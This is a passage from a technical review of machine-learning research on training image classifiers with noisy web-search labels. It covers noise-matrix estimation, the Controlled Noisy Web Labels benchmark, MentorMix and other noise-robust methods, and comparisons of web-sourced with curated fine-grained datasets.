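De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) present the newest method in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*. It uses groups of pictures instead of relying on a network's probability for a single picture. For each class, they train a selector to pick a group with as high a share of that class's label as possible, subject to a minimum group size, and then count the labels in the group. They prove a limit on the error for a finite number of pictures, which they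 believe is the first such guarantee. In tests on letters and handwritten digits, the error kept falling as they added pictures, while the anchor-point method's error levelled off.

The guarantee has two parts, and both are weak for fine-grained web sets. The first part is bias, which arises when even the purest group contains other classes. De Juan and colleagues multiply that impurity by 2 divided by a margin, which is the chance that a picture of the class gets its label minus the highest chance that a picture of any other class gets that label. If those chances are 65% and 5%, the multiplier is about 3.3, and a group with 2% impurity could put the estimate off by about 7 points. If they are 55% and 45%, as they might be for two similar sparrows, the multiplier is 20, and the same impurity could put the estimate off by as much as 40 points. Without anchor points, some of this bias remains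 no matter how many pictures there are.

The second part is sampling error, at most √(2 ln(*K*/*δ*)/*m*) for *K* classes, *m* pictures in the group and a failure probability of *δ*. For 200 classes and a 5% failure probability, getting this below 5 points takes about 6,600 pictures per class. Web-bird has about 92 per class, which gives a bound of 42 points. The bound is a worst case, so real errors should be smaller, but the guarantee is almost uninformative for a set like Web-bird. De Juan and colleagues also note that the method scales poorly with the number of classes.

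### Other information that can fix the rate

Several labels for the same picture can replace anchor points. Liu and colleagues prove that three independent noisy labels per picture are enough to recover that picture's matrix, and that fewer aren't enough in general. The labels must also be informative, meaning that no row of the matrix is a combination of the others.

The 70:30 case shows why repeated labels help. If the pictures show one clear class and 30% of labels are random errors, three labellers would often disagree, and all three would choose A for only 34% of the pictures. If photographs can't separate the species but every label is right, perhaps because the labellers saw the living bird, all three would agree every time. Two labels per picture would be enough to distinguish these cases, but telling some other pairs of explanations apart takes a third.

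A web search gives each picture one label. Running the same query on a second search engine doesn't add an independent label, since both engines use the same caption. Liu and colleagues discuss borrowing the labels of a picture's two nearest neighbours, the pictures most similar to it in a network's internal features. This works if the picture and both neighbours show the same class. In earlier measurements they cite, that was true for more than 99% of pictures with features learned from correct labels, but only around 80% with features learned from noisy ones. It is probably true less often for sparrows, because the picture most like one sparrow may well show another species.

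Another approach, from Zhang and colleagues, assumes that the logarithm of the ratio between how common a picture is in one class and how common it is in another is a linear function of chosen features of the picture. If no feature is redundant, the noisy data then determine the matrix, the size of each class and the true class probabilities, without anchor points. For photographs, they suggest taking the features from a pretrained network. If the assumption is wrong, the method will still produce a noise rate, and the output may not reveal the mistake.

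*MIND* (2026) handles image-dependent noise by assuming a limited number of error types, each with its own matrix. It needs some images that certainly belong to each error type, and these are another form of anchor points.

The remaining option is to use outside information. The main result of *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), a theory chapter on two-class problems, assumes that the learner knows an upper limit on the noise rate. The chapter also shows how to estimate such a limit from a separate set of examples. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) states that estimating the matrix accurately requires prior knowledge or a well-labelled subset, and names WebVision as a dataset whose noise rate is hard to estimate. Many training methods therefore require the user to guess the rate.

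### The most-frequent-label condition

A network is most accurate on noisy labels when it predicts the most frequent label for each kind of image. So if an image always determines its true class, training on noisy labels leads to the right classifier exactly when the true class is the most frequent label for every kind of image. Zhu and colleagues prove this for any number of classes and for noise that depends on the image.

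Suppose pictures of species B get label B 55% of the time and label A 45% of the time. With enough pictures, the network learns to call them B. If they instead get label B 45% of the time and label A 55%, it learns to call them A, and its accuracy on species B drops from 100% to zero. With 200 equally common classes, this change raises the overall noise rate by 0.05 points and lowers test accuracy by 0.5 points.

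High noise rates can also be harmless. If the wrong labels spread evenly over the other classes, the true class stays the most frequent label until the noise rate reaches (*K* − 1)/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes. This threshold is 90% for 10 classes and 99.5% for 200. Zhu and colleagues confirmed it for 10 classes using handwritten digits with symmetric noise, where accuracy held up well until the noise rate was close to 90% and then collapsed.

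These results assume many pictures. If Web-bird had 92 pictures of species B, each with a 55% chance of being labeled B and a 45% chance of being labeled A, label A would outnumber label B by chance about one time in seven.

A class can also meet the condition on average while some of its pictures fail it. Suppose 80% of a species' pictures show males, 70% of which are labeled correctly. The other 20% show females, 40% of which are labeled correctly and 60% of which are labeled as the same other species. Overall, 64% of the labels are correct, close to the average that Sun and colleagues counted for Web-bird, but the network would learn to misidentify every female.

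The labels can still contain enough information to separate the classes when the condition fails. Suppose pictures of A get label A 90% of the time, and pictures of B get label A 55% of the time. Label A is the most frequent for both, so a model trained without correction predicts A for everything. But the label shares still differ, so anyone who knew the noise matrix could tell the two classes apart. For two classes, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) uses a weaker condition, that the two error rates add up to less than 100% for every picture. Here they add up to 65%.

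Checking the most-frequent-label condition would take more expert work than counting the noise rate. A sample of 50 pictures per class can't distinguish 55% from 45%, let alone for each plumage. Labelling every picture in Web-bird would show whether the condition holds for that set, but anyone with that many expert labels could train on them.

When photographs don't determine the class, the condition is stricter. Suppose a group of pictures is 52% A and 48% B, and the only label errors are the 10% of A pictures labeled B. The share labeled A falls to 46.8%, and the network switches to B. Zhu and colleagues prove that only symmetric noise leaves the most likely class unchanged for every possible set of class probabilities, though its rate may vary between pictures. The switch in this example lowers accuracy only slightly, from 52% to 48%.

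### Open-set pictures

A map of the Hooded Oriole's range belongs to none of the listed classes, so no row of the matrix applies to it. Adding a row for "none of these" gives the matrix 201 rows and 200 columns, and the equations then no longer determine the true class probabilities. The anchor-point method doesn't help either, because it looks for the pictures most likely to have a given label, and no picture has the label "none of these".

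Open-set noise can also be undetectable from the labels. If every Black-hooded Oriole in the collection has the label "Hooded Oriole", the labels are consistent and don't distinguish these mistakes from correctly labelled Hooded Orioles with unusual plumage.

Maps and T-shirts look nothing like the birds in a curated test set, so they don't change which label is most frequent among pictures of birds. In theory, with enough pictures and a flexible enough network, they should do no harm on that test set, which supports the guess by Krause and colleagues that cross-domain noise matters less. Birds of unlisted species are more dangerous because they can change the most frequent label. Suppose the collection has 100 pictures of species B, 55 labelled B and 45 labelled A, and 20 pictures of an unlisted species that looks like B, all labelled A. Among the pictures that look like species B, label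 A then leads by 65 to 55, and the network gets species B wrong, although no entry in the matrix has changed.

Ortego, Arazo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions*, chose 100 classes from the curated ImageNet collection and treated the other 900 as unlisted. Like Wang and colleagues, they switched labels to make closed-set noise and swapped pictures to make open-set noise. For each kind, they made a uniform version and a non-uniform version based on the mistakes of four trained networks, in which similar classes replaced each other more often. They found that non-uniform open-set noise resembled real web noise best. It was also harder to detect than uniform noise, because the network's errors on wrong and right pictures overlapped more.

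### When ignoring the noise is near-optimal

Zhu and colleagues also ask how much any method could gain over plain training. They define a relative signal strength for each kind of picture. When the picture certainly shows one class, the strength is the share of noisy labels that name the true class minus the share that name the most common wrong class. A 70:30 split in favor of the true class gives a strength of 0.4, and a 55:45 split gives 0.1. If the true class isn't the most frequent label, the strength is zero.

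Suppose there are *n* training pictures, and all but a share *ε* of pictures have a strength above *κ*. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method's expected extra error over the best possible classifier is at least (1 − 1/*K*)*ε* plus a term proportional to 1/(*κ*√*n*). Plain training, which picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels, comes close to this limit. Its extra error is at most *ε* plus a term of the same form, up to a logarithmic factor and a factor for the classifier's complexity. Adding pictures shrinks the second term but not the first, and classes split 55:45 need about 16 times as many pictures as classes split 70:30 to make the second term equally small. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for two classes, with a limit proportional to the noise level.

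"Near-optimal" here describes the worst case for someone who has only the noisy labels and knows nothing else about the errors. A method that uses a correct matrix, or a few trusted labels, can do better on a particular dataset.

The result also doesn't cover the usual way of training large networks, which memorise wrong labels if trained long enough. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that specialised methods often beat plain training by a wide margin there. They propose taking image features from a network trained without the noisy labels and fitting only a simple classifier to those labels. They tested this on CIFAR-N, a version of CIFAR with labels from human annotators, including their mistakes. Using features from DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, they reached 83.2% on the 100-class version, against 73.8% for the best specialised method they compared. On the noisiest 10-class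 version they scored 95.7%, slightly below the best method's 96.3%. Much of the gain presumably comes from the quality of the DINOv2 features, which also help a lot when the labels are clean.

In that noisiest version about 40% of the labels are wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that at most about 4% of pictures have a wrong class as their most frequent label. This explains how a simple classifier can do so well. However, the classes are things like cats and trucks, and the share could be much larger for bird species, where most of the wrong labels can go to a single look-alike.

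## Experiments with image-search noise at known levels

Researchers can't work out from theory how much harm real search errors do, because the harm depends on which pictures get which wrong labels. Measuring it takes training sets that differ only in their noise rate, and for years no such sets contained real search errors. Researchers could add synthetic noise at any rate, but they had to choose its pattern, and a small change in the pattern can reverse the result. In 2017 one team reported that networks do badly on wrong labels, and another reported that they tolerate very large numbers of them. Web training sets such as WebVision contain real errors, but each has a single noise rate that nobody knows exactly.

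*Beyond Synthetic Noise*, by Lu Jiang of Google and three colleagues, filled this gap. They collected image-search results, paid people to identify the mislabeled ones, and added those to curated datasets in measured amounts.

### The benchmark

Jiang and colleagues started from two curated sets, Stanford Cars and Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 ImageNet classes of everyday things and animals in pictures of only 84 by 84 pixels. They searched Google with text queries, made of the class name plus a broader category, and with training pictures, for which Google returned similar images. A duplicate detector then removed pictures nearly identical to test pictures. Text queries supplied 82% of the images in the final benchmark, and picture queries supplied the other 18%.

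For each of 212,588 pictures, three to five annotators from Google's data-labelling service judged whether the label was correct, and the majority decided. They made about 800,000 judgements in all and disagreed on only 11% of the pictures. The majority judged the label wrong for 54,400 pictures for Mini-ImageNet and 12,629 for the cars.

To build a training set with a 40% noise rate, for example, Jiang and colleagues replaced 40% of each class's correct pictures with rejected search results labeled with the same class name. They did this at ten noise levels: 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 80%. For comparison, they made sets with synthetic noise at the same levels by switching labels at random. They call the image-search noise red and the synthetic noise blue. They tested every network on the same curated test set.

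An average car class has about 42 training photographs. At the 40% noise level of the image-search set, the class "AM General Hummer SUV 2000" therefore has about 25 photographs of that Hummer and 17 that Google returned and the annotators rejected. At the same level of the synthetic set, it has about 25 photographs of the Hummer and 17 of cars from the other classes.

### Accuracy at each level

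Jiang and colleagues trained some networks from scratch, starting with random weights, and fine-tuned others on the new pictures, starting with networks already trained on the curated ImageNet collection. For each run they recorded the peak accuracy, which is the best test score at any point in training, and the final accuracy, which is the test score when training ended. Peak accuracy overstates every method's performance because finding the peak requires the test labels.

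With plain training (no special handling of noise), fine-tuned networks averaged 82.4% peak accuracy on cars across the ten levels of image-search noise and 70.0% across the ten levels of synthetic noise. Networks trained from scratch averaged 77.7% and 53.8%. The gap between the two kinds of noise varies with the noise level, as the fine-tuning results for cars show.

| Noise rate | Correct pictures per class | Image-search noise: peak | Final | Synthetic noise: peak | Final |
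| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 42 | 91.0% | 90.7% | 91.2% | 90.6% |
| 10% | 37 | 89.2% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 20% | 33 | 86.9% | 86.2% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| 30% | 29 | 85.0% | 84.3% | 76.7% | 68.2% |
| 40% | 25 | 82.2% | 81.4% | 69.3% | 56.8% |
| 50% | 21 | 78.4% | 76.7% | 58.8% | 44.1% |
| 60% | 17 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 47.5% | 32.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 60.0% | 57.7% | 16.1% | 10.8% |

The 30% row is the closest to Web-car, where Sun and colleagues judged about a third of the labels wrong. At that level, image-search noise lowers peak accuracy by 6 points and synthetic noise lowers it by more than 14. *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels* (Jiang and Yang, 2020), a plain-language account of the work, gives an example with a much larger gap, with 66% accuracy under image-search noise and 9% under synthetic noise at the 60% level. Those figures are for training from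 scratch, where random label switches stop the network from learning much. With fine-tuning, the figures are 73% and 48%.

In the last row, with 80% random noise and 8 correct pictures per class, accuracy was 16%. In theory, the same noise would be harmless with unlimited pictures, because the true class would still be the most frequent label.

On Mini-ImageNet, whether accuracy was higher with image-search noise or synthetic noise depended on the training method. With training from scratch, peak accuracy averaged 64.9% with image-search noise and 58.3% with synthetic noise, even though the synthetic sets had 60,000 images and the image-search sets 50,000. With fine-tuning, accuracy was slightly higher with synthetic noise, at 82.3% against 81.6%. But fine-tuning is a poor test here because the 100 classes come from ImageNet, so the starting network had already learned them from correct labels.

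### Why search errors do less harm

Jiang and colleagues suggest that wrong search results are partly useful because they resemble the class. They give the example of a Honda Civic and a Honda Accord, which are likely to be confused because they look alike from the side, though not from the front. A side view of an Accord labelled "Civic" still shows the network a Honda.

Another possible explanation is which classes the mislabeled images belong to. In the synthetic sets, every mislabeled image shows a car from one of the test classes, so the network learns wrong names for cars it is later tested on. Wrong search results are often open-set noise, such as the flies among the pictures for "ladybug", which belong to none of the test classes.

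Two results favour the class-list explanation. In one, reported in *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. They switched labels in Stanford Cars and CUB either at random or with a probability that depended on the picture, as search errors do. At a 40% noise rate, the picture-dependent switches did more harm, with peak accuracy of 80.6% against 85.1% for random switches on cars, and 69.6% against 73.1% on birds. So noise that depends on the picture isn't mild in itself when all the true classes are on the list.

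In an appendix to *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the image-search sets without the image-to-image results. On cars, this made noise less harmful. The standard deviation of final accuracy across the ten noise levels, a measure of how much noise matters, fell from 10.4 points to 6.7 with fine-tuning and from 14.6 to 9.6 with training from scratch. The removed pictures presumably looked most like the class, so the opposite should have happened if resemblance made wrong pictures useful. Mini-ImageNet showed no consistent change. Jiang and colleagues call the versions comparable, but a drop of a third is large for a source that supplies less than a fifth of the pictures. Web training sets such as Web-car come from text queries alone, so for cars the main results probably overstate the harm that search errors do.

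Neither result is decisive. The annotators recorded only whether each label was right, so it is unknown how many of the rejected car pictures showed another car on the list.

### The missing drop

Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn shared patterns before they memorise wrong labels. If so, test accuracy should rise to a peak and then fall. On cars with 40% synthetic noise, the fine-tuned network's accuracy peaked at 69.3% and finished at 56.8%. With 40% image-search noise, it peaked at 82.2% and finished at 81.4%. Even at 80% image-search noise, it fell only 2.3 points from its peak, so stopping training early would have gained little with this kind of noise.

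Jiang and colleagues conclude that networks may not learn patterns first on image-search noise, at least for fine-grained classes. They suggest that patterns are hard to find because wrong search results come unevenly from an unlimited number of classes. But the drop from peak accuracy could vanish for other reasons. Memorising images from outside the dataset's classes may not reduce accuracy on a test set that contains no such images. Or the wrong images may share a pattern that the network learns as early as the correct one, in which case they already lower the peak.

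There is some evidence that the damage happens early in training. *Fine-Grained Classification with Noisy Labels* (Wei, Feng and colleagues, 2023) compared random label switches with asymmetric ones, where all the wrong labels in a class go to one other class. On Stanford Cars, plain training with 30% asymmetric noise peaked at 58.1% and finished at 57.4%, while with 40% random noise it peaked at 51.4% and finished at 45.6%. The asymmetric errors are also artificial, but they share a pattern, and the drop after the peak nearly vanished. A shared pattern doesn't always remove the drop, however, since on Stanford Dogs the network lost 7 points after its peak under 30% asymmetric noise.

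The absence of a drop in accuracy after the peak is also specific to cars. On Mini-ImageNet with 40% image-search noise, a network trained from scratch peaked at 64.5% and finished at 54.7%, and a fine-tuned one fell from 80.7% to 74.0%. For cars, the contrast with synthetic noise is less clear when training starts from scratch, because the drop under synthetic noise was never more than 3.2 points. Jiang and colleagues plot the drop as a share of the peak, which makes a fall from 3.1% to 1.3% at the highest noise level look very large.

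Where accuracy peaks during training, it may be possible to find the peak without trusted labels. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) introduces Label Wave, a method that tracks how much the network's predictions on its own training pictures change from one pass to the next. The paper reports that the stopping point Label Wave chose gave 57.2% on WebVision, compared with 57.6% for the best possible choice. On Clothing1M and a set of food photographs, it also came within about 0.6 points of the best. For car models under image-search noise, early stopping would recover little accuracy.

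### MentorMix

Jiang and colleagues also propose a training method, MentorMix, that combines two older ones. MentorNet gives suspicious pictures less weight, and Mixup trains on blends of two pictures. For each small batch of pictures, MentorMix starts from small-loss selection, which treats the pictures with the lowest network error, or loss, as the most likely to be correctly labeled.

1. **Weight.** Compute the loss of every picture. Set a threshold from a chosen percentile of recent losses (the 70th, 80th or 90th), and give a picture weight 1 if its loss is below the threshold and 0 if it is above.
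2. **Sample.** For each picture, draw a partner from the same batch at random, favouring pictures with weight 1. The formula makes a picture with weight 1 about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as one with weight 0.
3. **Mix.** Blend the two pictures pixel by pixel in a random proportion, and blend their labels in the same proportion. A picture with weight 1 gets the larger share of its blend, and a picture with weight 0 gets the smaller share.
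4. **Weight again.** Compute the loss on the blend and, if it is high, leave the blend out. This step is optional and helps mainly at high noise rates.

A blend of 70% of a Hummer picture and 30% of a Dodge picture has the label "0.7 Hummer, 0.3 Dodge". The network can't easily memorise a wrongly labelled picture because the picture keeps appearing in different blends.

With networks trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet at 50% noise, MentorMix raised peak accuracy from 52.9% to 69.2% when the noise was synthetic, but only from 60.9% to 63.3% when it came from image search. Part of the difference is that image-search noise had done less damage, which left less room for improvement. The rest probably comes from how MentorMix weights examples, since it gives more weight to those with low loss. A randomly switched label usually clashes with the picture and produces a high loss, but a wrong search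 result can look much like the class it was filed under, so it gets a low loss and a high weight.

Feng, Tzimiropoulos and Patras (2024), in *CLIPCleaner*, show this happening in WebVision. After one pass through the data, many of the low-loss pictures labelled "tench", a fish, did not show a tench but had similar colours or textures. They also note that small-loss selection is partly circular, because the network used to judge the labels is trained on them. They instead use CLIP to choose the pictures by comparing each one with written descriptions of the classes.

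The 2.4-point gain may have little to do with noise. On the image-search set at the 0% level, where every label is right, MentorMix gained 3.4 points. At 50% noise, Mixup, which blends images but doesn't weight them, scored 63.2%, almost the same as MentorMix, so the weighting added very little. Blending images is a good way to train on a small dataset whether or not its labels are right.

MentorMix helped more on cars. At 50% image-search noise, fine-tuning with it reached 84.3%, against 78.4% for plain training and 81.7% for Mixup. But in training from scratch on cars with image-search noise, dropout, an old technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, averaged 84.1% and MentorMix 83.6%. This contradicts the paper's claim that MentorMix consistently beats the other methods.

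### How far the design can be trusted

The benchmark gives every class the same noise rate, but noise in real searches varies by class, as WebVision's very different counts for "Tractor" and "lighter" showed. Jiang and colleagues therefore had to find wrong pictures even for classes that searches get right. They found so few for "hotdog" that they had to shrink the image-search version of Mini-ImageNet to 50,000 pictures. At the 80% level, about 400 of the hotdog pictures are wrong, a higher proportion than any ordinary search for hotdogs would return. An average over classes with equal noise also can't show what happens when a few classes are nearly all wrong and the rest are nearly clean.

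The annotators were professional labellers but not car experts. In the main version of the benchmark, their mistakes affect only the noise, because the correct pictures come from Stanford Cars. A non-expert will readily reject a picture of a dashboard or a lorry, but will often accept last year's model of the right car. The rejected pictures that became noise are therefore the easier errors, and probably include too few of the confusions that make fine-grained classes hard. The annotators may also have rejected some correct pictures, which then count as noise but teach the network the right label. Both mistakes make image-search noise look milder than it is, while the image-to-image results have the opposite effect.

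Raising the noise level also removes correct pictures. The comparison between image-search and synthetic noise on cars is still fair, because both sets have the same number of correctly labelled pictures at each level. But the fall in accuracy from 91.0% to 82.2% at 40% image-search noise combines the harm from adding 17 wrong pictures per class with the harm from losing 17 correct ones. Separating the two would require training on the 25 remaining correct pictures alone, which the published comparison doesn't include. If that training also gave about 82%, the wrong pictures would have done no harm.

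A real web training set isn't short of correct pictures in this way. Web-car has about 109 pictures per class, so if 67% are right, each class has about 73 correct ones, more than Stanford Cars has at 0% noise. In that respect, the table's 30% row would be too pessimistic a forecast for Web-car.

In the main version, the correctly labeled pictures come from the curated set and the mislabeled ones from Google. A network might therefore learn to tell the sources apart, which could have been a serious flaw. Jiang and colleagues checked this by building sets in which both kinds of pictures came from the web. With fine-tuning, the spread of final accuracy on cars was 10.4 points, the same as in the main version.

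The benchmark also includes only pictures that Google listed as free to use or share, so photographs from dealers and car magazines are probably rarer in it than in an ordinary search. Google's data page, *Controlled Noisy Web Labels*, describes the collection as links to pictures, so copies downloaded in different years may not match.

Later work has mostly not used the benchmark's car images. *Is your noise correction noisy?* (2022) uses the benchmark at 32 by 32 pixels, which is enough to tell a hotdog from a ladybug but would be too low to show the grille or badge that distinguishes two car models.

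### Synthetic noise on four fine-grained sets

Wei, Feng and colleagues tested whether existing methods work on look-alike classes, which matters if search errors for cars and birds include many look-alikes. Using synthetic noise on Stanford Dogs, Stanford Cars, FGVC-Aircraft and CUB, they compared plain training with nine other methods, most of them developed on everyday classes.

At 20% random noise, the other methods had lower peak accuracy than plain training in 15 of 36 comparisons. On aircraft, plain training reached 56.5%, compared with 39.5% for a loss function designed to be robust to noise and 42.6% for Co-teaching, in which two networks choose low-loss pictures for each other. Selecting low-loss pictures works poorly here because a correctly labelled picture of a hard variant can have as high a loss as a mislabelled one. DivideMix, however, is a general method that beat plain training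 on all four sets and scored 80.6% on aircraft. It treats high-loss pictures as unlabelled and guesses their labels.

Wei, Feng and colleagues then propose an addition to such methods, called SNSCL. It builds on contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar internal features to pictures of one class and different features to pictures of other classes. Wrong labels are a danger, because they pull the wrong pictures together. SNSCL deals with this in three ways:

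- It estimates from each picture's loss the probability that the label is right. If the probability is 50% or less, it replaces the label with a blend of the label and the network's own prediction.
- It keeps a store of 32 recent examples per class for comparison. Pictures with trusted labels always enter the store, and doubtful ones enter only some of the time.
- It adds random variation to the features themselves, so that nobody has to design picture distortions for each dataset.

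At 40% random noise, adding SNSCL to plain training raised peak accuracy from 51.4% to 76.7% on cars, from 45.7% to 70.5% on aircraft and from 54.1% to 68.8% on birds. It also nearly removed the drop in accuracy after the peak. The gains depended on SNSCL's safeguards, since contrastive learning without them scored 53.3% on birds, slightly below plain training.

These gains were measured on randomly switched labels, and they shrink on real errors, as MentorMix's did. On Food-101N, a set of food photographs from the web with roughly 20% wrong labels, SNSCL added 3.8 points to plain training but only 0.5 to DivideMix. Wei, Feng and colleagues did not test web pictures of birds, cars or aircraft. Their study shows that look-alike classes make noise harder to handle, but not how well SNSCL would handle search errors for those classes.

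### Better pretrained networks

The most practical finding in *Beyond Synthetic Noise* is that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better after fine-tuning on image-search noise. Jiang and colleagues tested seven networks with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 83.3%, and found a correlation of 0.88 on cars and 0.91 on Mini-ImageNet. With only seven networks, the usual 95% interval for the cars correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.98. The Mini-ImageNet correlation is less informative because the pretraining data included those classes. The correlation disappeared when they trained the same networks from scratch, so the advantage came from what the networks had learned in pretraining, not from their design.

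Later experiments fit that advice. With 40% of the labels in Stanford Cars switched at random, plain training reached a peak accuracy of 51.4% in the study by Wei, Feng and colleagues, 69.3% in that by Jiang and colleagues, and 85.1% in that by Wei, Li and colleagues, who started from CLIP. The studies differ in more than the network, but the 34-point range is larger than the gain from most noise-handling methods. With CLIP, several of those methods did worse than plain training, including early-learning regularisation, which holds the network close to its early predictions (77.0%), and a method that splits the images by loss (83.1%).

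Wei, Li and colleagues did better by learning two text prompts for CLIP per class, one that should match correct pictures and another that serves as a threshold. Their method keeps a picture only if it matches the first prompt better than the second, then fine-tunes the whole network on the pictures it keeps. At 40% random noise, it reached 90.8% accuracy on cars. On the 50-class part of WebVision, which has real label errors, it reached 85.1%, against 84.6% for plain training.

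CLIP's accuracy on cars also hardly fell after its peak, even with random noise, going from 85.1% to 84.9% by the end of training. That may only reflect short training, because pretraining delays memorisation but doesn't prevent it. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, fine-tuned two newer ImageNet-pretrained networks for 40 passes through the data. After two passes the networks had fitted few of the wrong labels, but by the end they reproduced 99% to 100% of them.

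That delay can be used to roughly estimate an unknown noise rate. On a version of CIFAR-10 with 39.4% wrong labels, the network's predictions differed from 39.5% of the labels after two passes through the training data, and from 0.6% after 40 passes. But on CIFAR-100 with its original labels, which are treated as correct, the predictions still differed from 8.8% of the labels after two passes because the classes are harder to tell apart. The overestimate would presumably be larger for fine-grained classes such as sparrow species or car model years.

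Li and colleagues propose a test that still works after memorisation. It checks which parts of the network a picture's label would change, and flags the label if the picture fits another class better. Look-alike errors are harder for this test to catch too. On a set with 1,000 classes, it caught 97% of the wrong labels when the experimenters picked the wrong species at random, but only 49% when they picked a relative of the true one.

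How much of a pretrained network should be retrained depends on the label noise. Zhu and colleagues compared training only a simple classifier on frozen ImageNet features with training the classifier and then fine-tuning the whole network. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, fine-tuning reached 95.9% accuracy and the simple classifier 90.2%. On the noisiest human labels, fine-tuning fell to 71.9% and the simple classifier to 85.3%. Wei, Li and colleagues saw the same trade-off with CLIP, and on clean labels full fine-tuning helped most on fine-grained sets. The choice is therefore difficult for bird species and car models, because fine-tuning adds detail the classifier needs but also makes it more vulnerable to label noise.

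CLIP can also classify images from class names alone, without the noisy labels. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports moderate accuracy for this approach on every dataset tested, but methods that learned prompts from the noisy labels while guarding against label errors did better.

None of these newer experiments uses the image-search version of Stanford Cars, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the original experiment with a current pretrained network. The 12-point advantage of image-search noise over synthetic noise on cars therefore still comes from experiments with a 2017 network design.

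## Training on search results compared with training on curated images

Jiang and colleagues took the correct pictures in their main experiments from curated sets, so those experiments don't show how well training on search results alone works. Krause and colleagues tested that case. They trained a network on curated pictures, trained the same network on unchecked Google results for the same classes, and scored both on the same curated test set. Training on search results gave higher scores for two of their four sets of classes and lower scores for the other two. Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison with their Bing pictures, and training on search results gave scores 11 to 24 points lower on all three of their sets.

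### The same network on two kinds of picture

Krause and colleagues used CUB, FGVC-Aircraft, Birdsnap (500 common bird species) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds). Their main network was Inception-v3, a general image classifier from Google. For Stanford Dogs, they started from a network pretrained without ImageNet's dog pictures, because the dataset is part of ImageNet. The table gives top-1 accuracy.

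| Training pictures | CUB | Birdsnap | FGVC-Aircraft | Stanford Dogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curated | 84.4% | 78.2% | 88.1% | 80.6% |
| Search results | 87.7% | 76.1% | 90.7% | 78.5% |
| Search results, filtered | 89.0% | 78.2% | 91.1% | 78.4% |
| Larger web set, then filtered results | 91.9% | 82.8% | 90.9% | 78.4% |
| Larger web set, filtered results, then curated | 92.2% | 83.9% | 94.5% | 84.0% |

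The unfiltered search results did better where the curated set was small. CUB has 30 training pictures per class and FGVC-Aircraft at most 67, while Birdsnap has about 95 and Stanford Dogs 100. Google returned up to about 800 pictures per class, which was probably its limit. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, but having many more pictures may make up for wrong labels until the curated set is big enough.

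The filter drops every image that appears in the search results for more than one class. If the same photograph appears under two sparrow names, at least one of the labels is probably wrong, and finding such duplicates doesn't require an expert. Filtering added 1.3 points on CUB and 2.1 on Birdsnap, but made almost no difference for aircraft and dogs. It removed few aircraft images because a short list of classes produces fewer overlaps.

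The filter misses a wrong picture that appears in the results for only one class. It can remove a Black-hooded Oriole from the results for "Hooded Oriole" only if there is also a search for "Black-hooded Oriole", so it should work better with a longer list of classes. Krause and colleagues also tried a few ways of removing maps, T-shirts and other cross-domain noise, but saw no improvement in early trials. This fits their guess that such pictures do little harm when the test set is curated.

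For the fourth row of the table, Krause and colleagues first trained on web pictures of many more classes and then fine-tuned on the filtered results for the tested classes. Starting with 10,982 bird species added 2.9 points on CUB and 4.6 on Birdsnap. The larger sets for aircraft (409 classes) and dogs (515) added nothing. They suggest that the bird set helped because it had more pictures and because the network learned from each one to tell a species from thousands of others. They didn't vary the number of classes to check this.

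The network trained only on web images reached 92.3% accuracy on CUB when its predictions were averaged over 144 crops of each test image. Estimates of human expert accuracy on that set range from 93% to 95.6%.

### What one web picture is worth

Krause and colleagues repeated the CUB training with growing numbers of filtered search results, taking the top-ranked ones first, to find out how many web pictures it takes to match a curated set. Accuracy kept rising until they ran out of results. From this curve, they estimated that one web picture is equivalent to 0.507 curated ones. At that rate, about 11,800 web pictures, or 59 per species, would match CUB's 5,994 curated ones.

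If 65% of the web labels were right, as in Web-bird, and the mislabeled pictures neither helped nor harmed, a web picture would be worth 0.65 curated ones on average. The lower estimate suggests that the mislabeled pictures did some harm, or that the correctly labeled ones were less useful for CUB's test than CUB's own training pictures.

How many curated images a web image is worth also depends on how many images the training set already has. For Birdsnap, Google returned nearly eight times as many images as the curated set contains, and training on them after filtering only matched the curated set's accuracy. A web image was therefore worth about 0.13 curated ones if all the returned images are counted, and somewhat more if only the filtered ones are. The figure of 0.507 therefore applies to small sets of common birds, and using it for other subjects is a guess.

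Krause and colleagues also compared search results with pictures checked by paid annotators through active learning, in which a classifier chooses the pictures that people label. They trained a classifier on the 12,000 curated pictures in Stanford Dogs and ran it on 1.71 million Flickr pictures that probably showed dogs. For each breed, they took the pictures the classifier was most confident about. Active learning often picks uncertain pictures instead, but here those were often too obscured or ambiguous for people to label. Three annotators judged each picture, and the majority decided. The team then retrained the classifier and repeated the process. Each round had a budget of 120,000 pictures, or 360,000 judgements.

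| Training pictures for Stanford Dogs | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Curated only | 80.6% |
| Curated, plus one round of checked pictures | 81.6% |
| Curated, plus two rounds of checked pictures | 82.1% |
| Curated, plus filtered search results | 82.6% |
| One round of active learning, cut to the number of filtered search results | 78.8% |
| Filtered search results only | 78.4% |

The last two rows differ by 0.4 points. With 8,580 test pictures, each score has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so the experiment found no clear benefit from checking. Dogs are a favourable case for search, however, because the web has many dog pictures with the breed in the caption. The result could be different for leafhoppers.

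### Why Sun and colleagues found the opposite

Sun and colleagues used VGG-16, an older network than Inception-v3. In the last row of the table, each of their web images counts as 0.507 curated images.

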